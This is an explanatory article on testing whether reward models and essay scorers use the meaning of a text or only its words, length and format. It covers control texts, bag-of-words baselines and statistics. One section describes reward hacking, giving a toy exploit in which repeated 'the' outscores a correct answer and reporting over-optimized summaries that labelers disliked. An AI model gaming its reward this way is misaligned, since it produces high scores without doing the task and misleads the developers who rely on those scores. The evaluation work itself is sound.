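# Testing whether a reward model reads a text or only its keywords

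## What a reward model is and how it can score a text without reading it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number scoring how good the answer is. Developers of language models train reward models on people's judgments, then use the scores where asking people would be too slow or expensive, mainly to train other models. How well this works depends on what in the text affects the score, which could be what the answer says or something simpler that tends to accompany a good answer, such as the right subject or vocabulary.

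Suppose a prompt describes a clinical trial in which patients on a new drug recovered faster than patients on a placebo, and asks for the result in one sentence. The answer "The drug outperformed the placebo" is correct, while "The placebo outperformed the drug" is false but uses exactly the same words. A reward model that reads the answers, in the sense that its score depends on their meaning, gives the first a higher score, but one that registers only which words occur must give both the same score. The same problem arises for any *scorer*, meaning any learned model that scores text, including automatic essay graders and language models used as judges.

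### How comparisons become a score

Developers usually start from comparisons because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, people can often pick the better of two answers more easily and reliably than they can put a number on one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Hired labelers looked at a Reddit post and two short summaries of it and chose the better summary. The team released 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarize, added a small layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labelers' choices.

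That is still the default design, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The language model processes the prompt x and the answer y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The added layer then turns the model's internal state at the last token into the score r(x, y). Some developers now use a language model instead of people to make the comparisons.

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

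$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If y₁ is the answer that the labeler preferred, the Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. The loss is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the two scores are equal, falls towards zero as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's, and grows without limit as it drops below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The loss therefore does not fix how scores for different prompts compare, and it is safest to compare answers to the same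 prompt.

### Why any feature that separates the pairs will do

The formula has no term for meaning. It requires only that the pairs be ranked correctly, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and a very crude model can do that.

A reward model can be built to take only a text's *bag of words* as input, which records how many times each word occurs but not the order. Both drug sentences have the same bag, with "the" twice and "drug", "placebo" and "outperformed" once each. A simple model of this kind has one weight per word, initially zero, and scores an answer by adding a word's weight each time it occurs. In this example, the model is trained on a single comparison, in which a labeler preferred "the drug outperformed the placebo" to "it is too early to say". Both answers initially score zero, so the loss is 0.69. One step of gradient descent, with step size 1, adds 0.5 to a word's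 weight for each time it occurs in the preferred answer and subtracts 0.5 for each time it occurs in the rejected one. The preferred answer then scores 3.5 and the rejected one −3, so the loss drops to 0.0015 and the model assigns the labeler's choice a probability of 99.8%.

As far as the training can register, this model has learned its lesson. It also gives 3.5 to "the placebo outperformed the drug".

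If the labeler had compared the two drug sentences with each other, the model would have learned nothing. Their bags of words are identical, so their scores are equal whatever the weights are, the loss stays at 0.69, and the gradient is zero. Only a network that takes word order into account could learn from such a pair. But such pairs rarely occur by chance, since two answers to a prompt normally differ in many words.

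Real reward models are large networks that do receive the order of the words, so nothing in their construction forces them into this error. The pressure from the loss is the same, though. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, write out its gradient, which for one pair is

$$\big(\sigma(\Delta) - 1\big)\left(\frac{\partial r(x,y_1)}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial r(x,y_2)}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

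where Δ is the lead of the preferred answer and θ stands for the network's parameters. The second factor moves the parameters towards whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the other one, vocabulary included. The first factor shrinks towards zero as the lead grows. Once an easy feature ranks most pairs correctly, then, little force remains to teach the network a harder one.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar argument about whole datasets. If many of the better answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the reward model may learn to score detail and politeness higher even on prompts where they are irrelevant. In mathematics, where checking an answer takes work, the model can score a solution by its amount of detail instead of its correctness.

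More data of the same kind does not necessarily help. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, divide the causes of a preference into quality, which depends on the prompt, and "artifacts", which depend only on the answers, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. They prove that ordinary training data cannot always reveal whether artifacts influence the preference. Their proof uses an extreme case, in which quality and artifact are perfectly correlated, so a model that rewards the artifact fits the labels exactly as well as one that rewards quality, but real correlations are weaker. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that if all the rejected answers are obviously bad, the comparisons may teach the model about format but not about subtle differences in truthfulness.

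Labelers also have surface preferences. *RSI Arena* (2026) collects people's votes between the answers of two models and fits a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for style. In its second stage of voting, the coefficient for answer length was 0.394, so between two equally rated models, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer could expect about 60% of the votes. The first-stage estimate was lower, at 0.169, and its 95% interval included zero. The number of list items had a clear positive effect in both stages, and a reward model that fitted these votes perfectly would also favor answers with more list items.

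### What developers do with the score

The simplest use is *best-of-n selection*. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of n up to 2,048. With the bag-of-words model above, the true and false drug sentences would tie.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model that writes the answers. The model in training is called the *policy* (Lambert). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from its starting point, partly because the reward model's scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, as *One Bias After Another*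 (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) notes, and to drive automated red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

Each of these uses involves a search for high scores, and a search finds flaws that a random sample of answers would not reveal. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the toy model, "the" is worth a full point because it occurred twice in the preferred answer, so the answer "the the the the the" scores 5 and beats the correct sentence. Reward hacking also happens with real reward models. When Stiennon and colleagues increasingly optimized policies against an early version of their reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries better. With further optimization the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

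### The cues, from coarse to fine

A scorer could rely on at least five kinds of cue. For each, the table gives an answer that a scorer relying on nothing finer than that cue could rate as highly as "the drug outperformed the placebo".

| Cue | An answer that could score just as well |
|---|---|
| Fluent text of the expected kind | "The committee approved the new budget" |
| Topic | "Doctors enrolled patients at six hospitals" |
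| Specific words | "placebo the outperformed drug the" |
| Word order | "The placebo outperformed the drug" |
| Truth of the statement, given the input | "Patients on the drug did better than patients on the placebo" |

The coarsest cue is a text's overall resemblance to a good answer, including its length and tone. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers and found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. The same cue can also raise scores in one model and lower them in another. An older model in their test gave wordy answers higher scores, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, gave wordy answers lower scores even when they were correct.

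Liu and colleagues point out that both answers in a training pair normally address the prompt. The comparisons therefore contain hardly any examples of an off-topic answer losing to an on-topic one, so the Bradley–Terry loss does little to train a reward model to respond to topic. The model may still do so because it was built from a language model.

Specific words are a finer cue than topic. In this example the cue is "placebo" and "outperformed", not medical vocabulary in general. A scorer can reward such words in their own right. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) shows that even single-token answers receive widely different scores. A scorer can also reward *lexical overlap*, the share of an answer's words that also appear in another text, such as the prompt or a reference answer. ROUGE, a long-standing automatic measure,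 scores summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. Measured against "the drug outperformed the placebo", the false drug sentence overlaps in all five words, while the true sentence "Patients who took the medicine recovered sooner" shares only "the". ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' supervised models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their model trained with human feedback.

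A reward model must be sensitive to word order to tell the two drug sentences apart, but that sensitivity can come from a preference for grammatical sequences, and both sentences are grammatical. It can also come from a pattern in medical writing, where drugs beat placebos more often than the reverse. A model that has learned this pattern would rank the pair correctly without using the trial report. To test for this, we can change the report so that the placebo group did better. If the model uses the report, it must then reverse its ranking of the two sentences.

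Stiennon and colleagues ran several tests that bear on these cues. Their larger reward model scored a post's own title above a random title 98.5% of the time, and above a title from the same subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) 97.2% of the time. It scored original summaries above versions with the participants' roles reversed about 97% of the time. This test is the closest to the drug pair, though a reversed summary may not keep exactly the same words. The same model scored a post's first three sentences above those sentences in shuffled order only 75.5% of the time, and a title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. The result for shuffled sentences is hard to interpret, since three sentences may summarize a post tolerably in any order. The result for doubled titles is clearer, because repeating a title doesn't improve it as a summary. Evidently, a reward model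 can respond to a subtle cue and still be unreliable on an obvious one.

### Why benchmark accuracy leaves the question open

An ordinary benchmark for reward models consists of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. A model can therefore gain accuracy from any cue that correlates with the better answers. For example, Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of the preferred answers are the longer ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens.

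Even high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show that a reward model reads the text. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 pairs, like the drug sentences, contain the same words in a different order. A scorer that sees only bags of words can do no better than guess on those 50, getting about 25 right, but it could in principle rank the other 950 correctly and score about 97.5%. Formatting can also raise a score. In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, the correct final answer is in a typeset box and the wrong one is under a heading, so a scorer could get all of these pairs right by looking for the box. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern and shows that small rewordings can disrupt models with 95% accuracy or more.

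One remedy is to measure which features go with high scores. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Its agreement with the human choices rose from 57% to 74%. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each dialogue for 19 features and estimated how many points each feature was worth. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as intended. Eloquence, which they class as unintended, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 but still earned points. The agreement rate shows neither change. This method can only measure features that someone has thought of.

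Another remedy is to compare the reward model with a baseline that has access only to words. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) reports a comparison with a baseline built on tf-idf, a method that weights words by their rarity and ignores their order. There is no evidence that a reward model reads the text unless it beats this baseline, and even then it may be reading, or may be using a shortcut that tf-idf cannot represent. To tell which, researchers need control texts that change one cue and keep the others, such as a correct answer with its words in random order. They also need to calculate the keyword-bag ceiling, which is the best result possible from words alone.

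## How to build the control texts and work out what words alone can earn

A control text is an altered version of the text under test, or a substitute for it, that lacks some cue a scorer might use. If the score barely changes, the scorer either didn't need that cue or could use another in its place. The *matched text* is the unaltered text, scored against the input it belongs to. For the drug-trial prompt in the previous section, the matched text is "The drug outperformed the placebo", and five controls are based on it.

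| Control | What it is | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-shuffled | The matched text with its words in random order | "placebo the outperformed drug the" | Word order, including grammar |
| Role-swapped | A fluent text with the same words but a different meaning | "The placebo outperformed the drug" | The correct statement |
| Same-topic | An intact answer to another prompt on the subject | "The vaccine halved infections among nurses" | The statement and most of its specific words |
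| Wrong-topic | An intact answer to a prompt on an unrelated subject | "The committee approved the new budget" | The topic as well |
| Generic | A fluent text that would fit almost any prompt | "The answer depends on several factors" | Specific content of any kind |

### Shuffling words, phrases and sentences

Word-shuffling preserves the bag of words and the length. The *order gap* is the score of the matched text minus the score of its word-shuffled version.

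One shuffle per text is risky when the texts are short. The drug sentence has 60 distinct word orders, since "the" occurs twice. One of them is the original and another is "the placebo outperformed the drug", which isn't disordered at all. It is safer to discard shuffles that happen to be fluent and to average the scores of several others. If a test uses n texts with k shuffles each, the standard error of the average order gap is

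$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + \omega^2/k}{n}},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gap between texts and ω is the standard deviation between shuffles of one text. With 200 texts and both standard deviations at 0.3, the standard error is 0.030 for one shuffle per text, 0.023 for five and 0.022 for twenty. Beyond about five shuffles, then, it is better to add texts.

Capital letters and full stops can show where a sentence began and ended even after its words are shuffled. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) gives an example in which "She was certain she had the flu" becomes "She had was she the certain flu", with the first and last words still in place. A tester can put everything in lower case and strip the punctuation, but must then do the same to the matched text. Otherwise the order gap includes any drop in score caused by the missing punctuation.

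You can also shuffle larger units. Shuffling whole sentences keeps each statement intact and changes only the order of the argument, as in Stiennon and colleagues' test with the first three sentences of a post. Shuffling runs of two or three words keeps expressions such as "side effects" together. If keeping these short runs whole restores most of the score, the scorer was using word order only over short distances. Shuffling larger units works better on longer texts. The drug sentence, for example, has only three phrases, and two of their six possible orders are fluent sentences.

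A high score for word-shuffled text doesn't prove that the scorer ignores order, because a capable network can often work out the original order from the words.

### Two meanings of "shuffled"

Some researchers use "shuffled" to mean reordering the words within a text. Others, including some who test written explanations of a model's internal activations, use it to mean keeping each text intact but pairing it with a different input. Calling the second kind *re-paired text* avoids confusion. Same-topic and wrong-topic texts are both re-paired.

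Shuffling a text's words cannot change its bag-of-words score, but re-pairing may lower the score sharply, since an answer about a budget has none of the words that suit a drug trial. If a "shuffled baseline" consists of re-paired texts, a scorer can therefore show a large lead over it while ignoring word order completely.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, make mismatched pairs by keeping the response and replacing its prompt. For unrelated prompts, they draw four others at random. For near ones, they take the four most similar to the original, either by tf-idf, which compares words, or by sentence embeddings, which are vectors meant to represent meaning. They exclude prompts from the same conversation. They also have a language model write three related prompts that ask for something else, and three paraphrases of the original. The paraphrases are a check in the opposite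 direction, because rewording a request should leave the answer's score roughly unchanged.

Some controls don't come out as planned. A same-topic text may happen to be correct, so someone has to check for this. For example, "The new treatment worked better than the dummy pill", borrowed from another trial, would also be true of this one. Failures can also be concentrated in one kind of item. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski got no valid paraphrase for 50 of their 519 prompts, and those 50 had a median length of 113 words, against 40 for the rest.

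Two features of the scores themselves also get in the way: the arbitrary constant that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves for each prompt, and the fact that some texts are simply better written than others. Suppose that the score is a sum of three parts,

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + q(y) + m(x,y),$$

where c is the prompt's constant, q is the text's general merit and m is how well the text fits the prompt. Comparing a single matched text with a single replacement mixes m with q, and changing the prompt instead mixes m with c. But if a permutation π gives every text to exactly one wrong prompt, the sums of c and q are the same before and after, and

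$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_{\pi(i)})\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[m(x_i,y_i) - m(x_i,y_{\pi(i)})\big].$$

Only the fit remains. For same-topic controls, the tester permutes texts within each topic.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data show that the prompt's constant can matter in practice. They replaced every response with the same reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." A response's own prompt should then outscore three related prompts about a quarter of the time. Five models were at that level, but two reached 0.43 and 0.47, so part of their apparent ability to match answers to related prompts must have come from the prompts alone.

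### Matching length and format

Re-paired and generic texts, unlike shuffled ones, can differ from the matched text in length and layout. A twelve-word generic reply, for example, is a poor control for a 300-word answer. The generic reply should be about as long as the matched text, with a similar number of paragraphs and list items.

These features can be strong cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict which answer is better. In RewardBench 2, the search found mostly structural features, such as length thresholds and counts of list items and formatting marks. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, nine of the top ten features were not words. In another, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean that the subset has no surface cues or that the search could not express them.

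Format also includes things a human reader never sees, such as the special marker that reward models often receive at the end of a text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left the marker out, the penalty for a random wrong prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use one. If a tester adds the marker to the matched texts but not to the controls, the difference in scores will partly reflect the marker.

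However, matching for length removes only differences in length. Texts by different authors or models also differ in style, so it is best to draw the controls from the same source as the matched texts.

### Role-swapped pairs

Role-swapped text is the hardest control to write, but it is the only one of the five that changes the meaning while keeping the same words and fluency. The easiest method is to swap two noun phrases around a verb that isn't symmetrical. "Outperformed" works, but "met" doesn't, because "the doctor met the president" means the same thing after the swap. Swapping the numbers in "rose from 12 to 18" gives "rose from 18 to 12", which is obviously false, so a scorer could reject it without looking at the input. "Changed from 12 to 18" avoids this problem because it is plausible in either order.

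Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a few examples from MNLI, a standard dataset for this task. The trained model wrongly labeled "The doctor advised the president" as following from "The president advised the doctor." They then tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap. The model was correct 98.7% of the time when the overlap pointed to the right answer, and 7.4% of the time when it pointed to the wrong one. The equally weighted average is 53%, which looks like guessing even though the model followed the overlap almost every time.

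For reward models, the best protection is to use every sentence pair twice, once with the original report and once with the reversed report described in the previous section. A scorer that ignores the report then has an accuracy of exactly 50%, whatever its bias about drugs and placebos. The share of pairs ranked correctly under both reports is even more informative, since it is 0% for a scorer that ignores the report, 25% for one that picks at random each time, and close to 100% for one that reads the report.

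### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester scores a set of answers and their controls with a reward model. Reward scores have no natural zero or unit, so the tester rescales each group's mean score by subtracting the generic texts' mean and dividing by the difference between the matched and generic means. The generic texts then average 0 and the matched texts average 1.

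| Text | Mean score | Step | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.00 | | |
| Wrong-topic | 0.10 | 0.10 | Specific content |
| Same-topic | 0.45 | 0.35 | The right topic |
| Word-shuffled | 0.80 | 0.35 | The right words, in disorder |
| Matched | 1.00 | 0.20 | Word order |

Shuffled matched text still scores four fifths of the way from generic to matched text. The remaining 0.20 is the order gap. Reading may not explain this gap, because shuffling destroys grammar as well as meaning, and the scorer may give low scores to ungrammatical text.

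Suppose the tester also shuffles the words of the same-topic texts, and their mean score falls from 0.45 to 0.25. Shuffling then lowers the score by 0.20 even when the text never answered the question, the same drop as in the matched text. If the reward model were reading, the score should fall more when shuffling destroys a correct answer than when it destroys an irrelevant one, so none of the drop can be attributed to lost meaning. The comparison also corrects the third step in the table, where the text gains the right words but loses its grammar. With word order held constant, the right words add 0.55, whether both texts are intact (1.00 − 0.45) or both are shuffled (0.80 − 0.25).

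The tester then tries 200 role-swapped pairs, each from a different prompt. The reward model ranks 110 of them (55%) correctly, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 62%, which includes the 50% expected from chance. The reward model clearly reacts to scrambled words, but there is no good evidence that it can distinguish a true sentence from a false one with the same words, so the order gap may reflect only a penalty for scrambling.

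The scorer may still sometimes use order to recover meaning, because a true accuracy of 60% would also fit this result. If the true accuracy were 55%, the tester would need about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of telling it apart from guessing.

Other patterns call for other conclusions:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Generic and wrong-topic texts score about as high as matched text | The scorer responds to fluency, length or format | Whether the texts are matched for length and layout |
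| Same-topic text scores about as high as matched text | The right topic is enough | Whether the same-topic texts happen to be correct |
| Small order gap, role-swapped pairs near 50% | The right words are enough | Whether there are enough pairs to detect a weak effect |
| Small order gap, role-swapped pairs well above 50% | The scorer uses order and partly recovers it from shuffled text | Longer texts, whose order is harder to recover |
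| Large order gap, role-swapped pairs near 50% | The scorer punishes disorder | The cost of shuffling a same-topic text |
| Role-swapped pairs correct only when the more usual statement is true | The scorer relies on what is plausible in general | Pairs with two opposite inputs |
| Role-swapped pairs far below 50% | A surface cue favors the wrong text | Word overlap with the input |
| Large order gap, most role-swapped pairs correct under both inputs | The scorer uses word order to compare the text with the input | Other kinds of statement, such as negations and quantities |

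### The keyword-bag ceiling

Accuracy on a whole benchmark can also be evidence of reading if it exceeds the *keyword-bag ceiling*, the best accuracy any scorer could reach from each text's bag of words alone. In the version used here, the scorer can still see the whole prompt.

Take another invented test. In 70% of its pairs the two answers differ in at least one word, and a scorer could in principle separate them all by vocabulary. In the other 30% the answers have identical bags, so a scorer that sees only bags must guess. The ceiling is

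$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85.$$

In general it is 1 − p/2, where p is the share of pairs with identical bags.

An accuracy of 0.83 on this test does not show that a reward model uses word order. The model could score about 0.83 by being correct on 97% of the separable pairs and at chance on the rest. It could also get there by being correct on 80% of the separable pairs and 90% of the identical-bag pairs, which would mean that it uses order fairly well and makes most of its errors for some other reason. Accuracy on the identical-bag pairs alone, which are 30% of the test, distinguishes the two cases, because any score reliably above one half on them requires order.

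An overall score above the ceiling is informative on its own. If a reward model scored 0.90, at most 0.70 could have come from the separable pairs, so at least 0.20 must have come from the identical-bag pairs. The model was therefore right on at least two thirds of the identical-bag pairs (0.20/0.30).

The ceiling can overstate how well bag-of-words scorers do in practice. For example, "The drug did work" and "The drug did not work" count as separable because they differ by one word, even though choosing between them takes some understanding of the report. Scoring above the ceiling is therefore strong evidence that a reward model uses word order, but scoring below it is only weak evidence that it doesn't. In ordinary preference data, hardly any pair of answers has identical bags of words, so the ceiling is close to 100% and no scorer can exceed it by a useful margin.

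### Training a scorer on words alone

For ordinary data, the practical substitute is to train a bag-of-words scorer and measure how well it does. Its result may underestimate the best score possible from words alone, since a better model might get more out of the same words.

*Winning Arguments* (2016) shows how far such an estimate can fall short. The data are pairs of arguments from an online discussion forum, one of which persuaded the person it was addressed to. Word count alone identified the persuasive argument 60% of the time from opening replies and 66% from whole chains of replies, and a bag-of-words model did about as well. Features describing how the argument's wording relates to the original post added another five points. Overlap between two texts can be computed from their two bags of words, without any word order, so these points were available from words alone. The bag-of-words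 model could not gain them because it had only the argument's own words.

A stronger model can also find more in the same restricted input. SNLI is another dataset for deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Earlier researchers had predicted its labels from the hypothesis alone with 67.0% accuracy, and Kavumba and colleagues reached 71.9% with RoBERTa. For MNLI they report a rise from 53.9% to 90.1%, but 90.1% is about what RoBERTa scores when given both sentences, so the result would need an independent check before anyone relied on it.

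A reward model that beats a bag-of-words baseline by a few points may not have used word order. It may have learned in earlier training that "medicine" and "drug" are near-synonyms, which a small model with one weight per word can't learn from a few thousand pairs. A fairer baseline is the same large network, trained and tested on texts with their words shuffled.

Training a new reward model on shuffled text shows how many of the dataset's labels a model can predict from words alone. Even if the new model does very well, the original one might still be using word order. Scoring shuffled text with the original model is informative about that model, though its scores may drop merely because it wasn't trained on such text.

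Kavumba and colleagues used shuffling in this way to study COPA, a test in which a model chooses which of two short sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. With the words inside each choice shuffled, RoBERTa chose correctly 78% of the time, where chance is 50%. They then separated the questions that most of their models had answered correctly in shuffled form from the rest. Models that they trained on small numbers of ordinary, unshuffled examples scored between 77% and 82% overall, which hid a large difference between the first group of questions, where they scored 82% to 88%, and the second, where they scored only 54% to 58%.

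The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than Kavumba and colleagues' conclusion that the models exploit superficial cues. The two choices usually differ in their words, and "worried" and "certain" carry meaning. Seven-word sentences are also fairly easy to unscramble. The leftover questions are by definition ones that RoBERTa had failed, so some may just be hard.

### Word-only and answer-only baselines on preference data

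A bag-of-words baseline removes word order, and an *answer-only baseline* removes the input. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) defines the answer-only baseline for multiple-choice questions. The language model picks the answer it scores highest without seeing the question, and ideally it does no better than chance. Tests of inference between sentences had already used this idea. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that on six of ten datasets, a model that saw only the hypothesis did significantly better than always choosing the most common label.

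On preference data, these baselines sometimes score almost as high as the models they are meant to test. The clearest case is EmoPrefer, in which people watched a video and chose the better of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, trained a simple regression on only the length of each description and the name of the model that wrote it. Without using any of the words in the descriptions, the regression scored 65.8 on a weighted accuracy measure (the F1 score). A language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the descriptions without the video, scored 66.5. A similar model that also had the video and sound scored 66.8.

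The regression had one unfair advantage, because it received the name of the model that wrote each description, which real judges don't get. But a tf-idf classifier could identify the model from the description's words with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A scorer that saw only a bag of words could therefore have recovered the name and done about as well as the regression.

Matching for length hardly helped. On the 310 pairs of similar length, the regression still scored 64.4 and the trained judges about 65. Yang and colleagues learned more from the 552 pairs in which people had preferred the description by the model that usually lost. On those pairs, the trained judges sided with the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. A subset in which the suspected cue points to the wrong answer is worth constructing for any preference dataset. A score in the mid-60s on this test is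 therefore no evidence that a judge compared the description with the video. The results don't show that the descriptions lack emotional content or that people chose by style, since some models may win more often because they describe the videos better.

*Personalized RewardBench* is a less clear-cut case. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one answer that meets a particular user's stated needs and another that avoids them. To check for shortcuts, they trained a classifier on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry almost no content. It was right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the subject area. A second classifier, which used features such as sentence length and punctuation, did about the same. Because neither exceeded 65%, Ma and colleagues conclude that there is no stylistic shortcut.

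That seems too optimistic. On questions about arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier reached 65.0%, while the six ordinary reward models they compared scored between 48.5% and 66.6%. The comparison between the classifier and the reward models is rough, because only the classifier had trained on the benchmark's own data. It was also tested on only a fifth of the items, so its figure could be off by several points. Still, if function words alone can yield 65%, a score of 66% is little evidence that a reward model has understood the user's needs.

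In their other, more convincing check, Ma and colleagues had a language model reword every answer, and the reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. The reward models evidently don't depend on the exact phrasing, though a paraphrase keeps the topic and many of the key terms. The better answers also share far more words with the list of the user's needs than the worse answers do. In arts and entertainment, the overlap scores were 0.317 for the better answers and 0.179 for the worse ones. A language model given this list chose correctly about 98% of the time or more. The natural baseline for that result would be to choose the answer that shares more words with the list.

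Some shortcuts are weak, such as picking the longer reply. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports results on HH-RLHF, a large public set of human choices between two assistant replies. Picking the longer reply was right on only 51.8% of 8,000 held-out pairs, while a linear classifier that used a language model's internal states reached 61.5%. Length can't explain most of that difference, but vocabulary still could, which a length rule doesn't test.

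A reward model may also need much less than the whole answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) describes reward models trained on truncated answers from SHP, a set of preferences between Reddit comments. On the safety questions in RewardBench, the model trained on full answers was 79.1% accurate, compared with 80.5% for the model trained on the first half of each answer and 75.9% for the one trained on the first quarter. Including the last three quarters of each answer in training therefore added about three points on this measure.

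These results and the tf-idf comparison in the previous section suggest that papers reporting a reward model's accuracy should also report the accuracy of a length rule, a bag-of-words model and an answer-only model on the same pairs.

### Statistics

Each control has a matched text with the same prompt, so the tester should subtract one score from the other for each prompt and average the differences. This removes the large variation between prompts. In an invented test with 200 prompts, scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, while the order gaps have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the average gap is 0.20, treating the matched and shuffled texts as two unrelated groups gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.40, while pairing them by prompt gives 0.16 to 0.24.

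Five shuffles of 200 answers yield 1,000 scores, but scores from the same prompt are not independent, so the tester treats the prompt as the unit of evidence and uses a *bootstrap by prompt*. The tester draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, takes all the texts that belong to each, recalculates the average gap, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample prompts in this way.

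Ignoring the grouping can change a conclusion. Suppose the 200 role-swapped pairs had come from only 20 prompts, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same prompt. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the 200 pairs would carry as much information as about 54 independent ones. The interval around 55% would run from about 42% to 68%.

A random scorer succeeds 50% of the time with two options, but only 25% when a text's own prompt has to beat three others and 20% when it has to beat four. Ties matter too, especially for the keyword-bag ceiling, because a bag-of-words scorer ties on every identical-bag pair. Kirin counts a tie as half correct, which gives the ceiling of 0.85 in the example above. Ma and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its score is strictly higher, so the same scorer would get none of the identical-bag pairs right and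 its ceiling would be 0.70.

When a judge sees both texts at once, the tester has to present them in both orders. Kirin reported 95.2% accuracy for a small evaluator that always saw the preferred reply first. In a later rerun, the evaluator's accuracy was 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the order reversed. Averaging its scores over the two orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

Trained baselines also need all the data from one prompt to stay on the same side of the train-test split. When Kirin's earlier linear classifier was tested on examples derived from its own training pairs, it scored 84.5%, 23 points more than in the corrected evaluation.

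Finally, the tester should confirm that the change is still in the text the model receives, because many models cut off long inputs. In one of Kirin's earlier evaluations, the software removed the end of long conversations, which was the only part where the two replies differed. This made 7.7% of the pairs identical, and they were counted as errors. A role-swapped sentence near the end of a long answer could be lost in the same way. The scorer would then receive two identical texts and seem unable to tell the originals apart.

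## Essay scorers tested with shuffled essays

An automatic essay scorer learns from human-graded essays, then grades new ones. School systems and language-testing companies use them in exams that can decide a college place or a visa. *The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines* (2021) classes most engines then in production as bag-of-words, because they used hand-built linguistic features. Newer scorers are neural networks that receive the words in order, so they could in principle follow an essay's argument. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three of these newer scorers in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* and concluded that they did not follow the argument.

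### The scorers and the essays

The essays came from ASAP, a public set of about 13,000 essays by school students on eight questions. Two people graded each essay. The four reading-comprehension questions were scored 0–3 or 0–4, the two argumentative ones 1–6 and 2–12, and the two narrative ones 0–30 and 0–60. The average essay length for a question ranged from 150 to 650 words.

SkipFlow, from 2018, adds features meant to capture how coherent an essay is from beginning to end. MANN (memory-augmented neural network, 2017) stores some essays from each grade and uses them to score new ones. Singla and colleagues designed the third scorer themselves. It runs the essay through BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context, then pools these representations and turns them into a score.

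All three scorers agreed well with the human graders. The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Scorer | Agreement with graders (QWK) | Score change after shuffling sentences | One essay, original | Same essay, top 40% of words, shuffled |
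|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | 0.764 | 10% | 25 out of 30 | 26 out of 30 |
| MANN | 0.78 | 2% | 16 out of 30 | 15 out of 30 |
| BERT-based | 0.74 | 3% | 4 out of 30 | 5 out of 30 |

### Shuffled sentences and words

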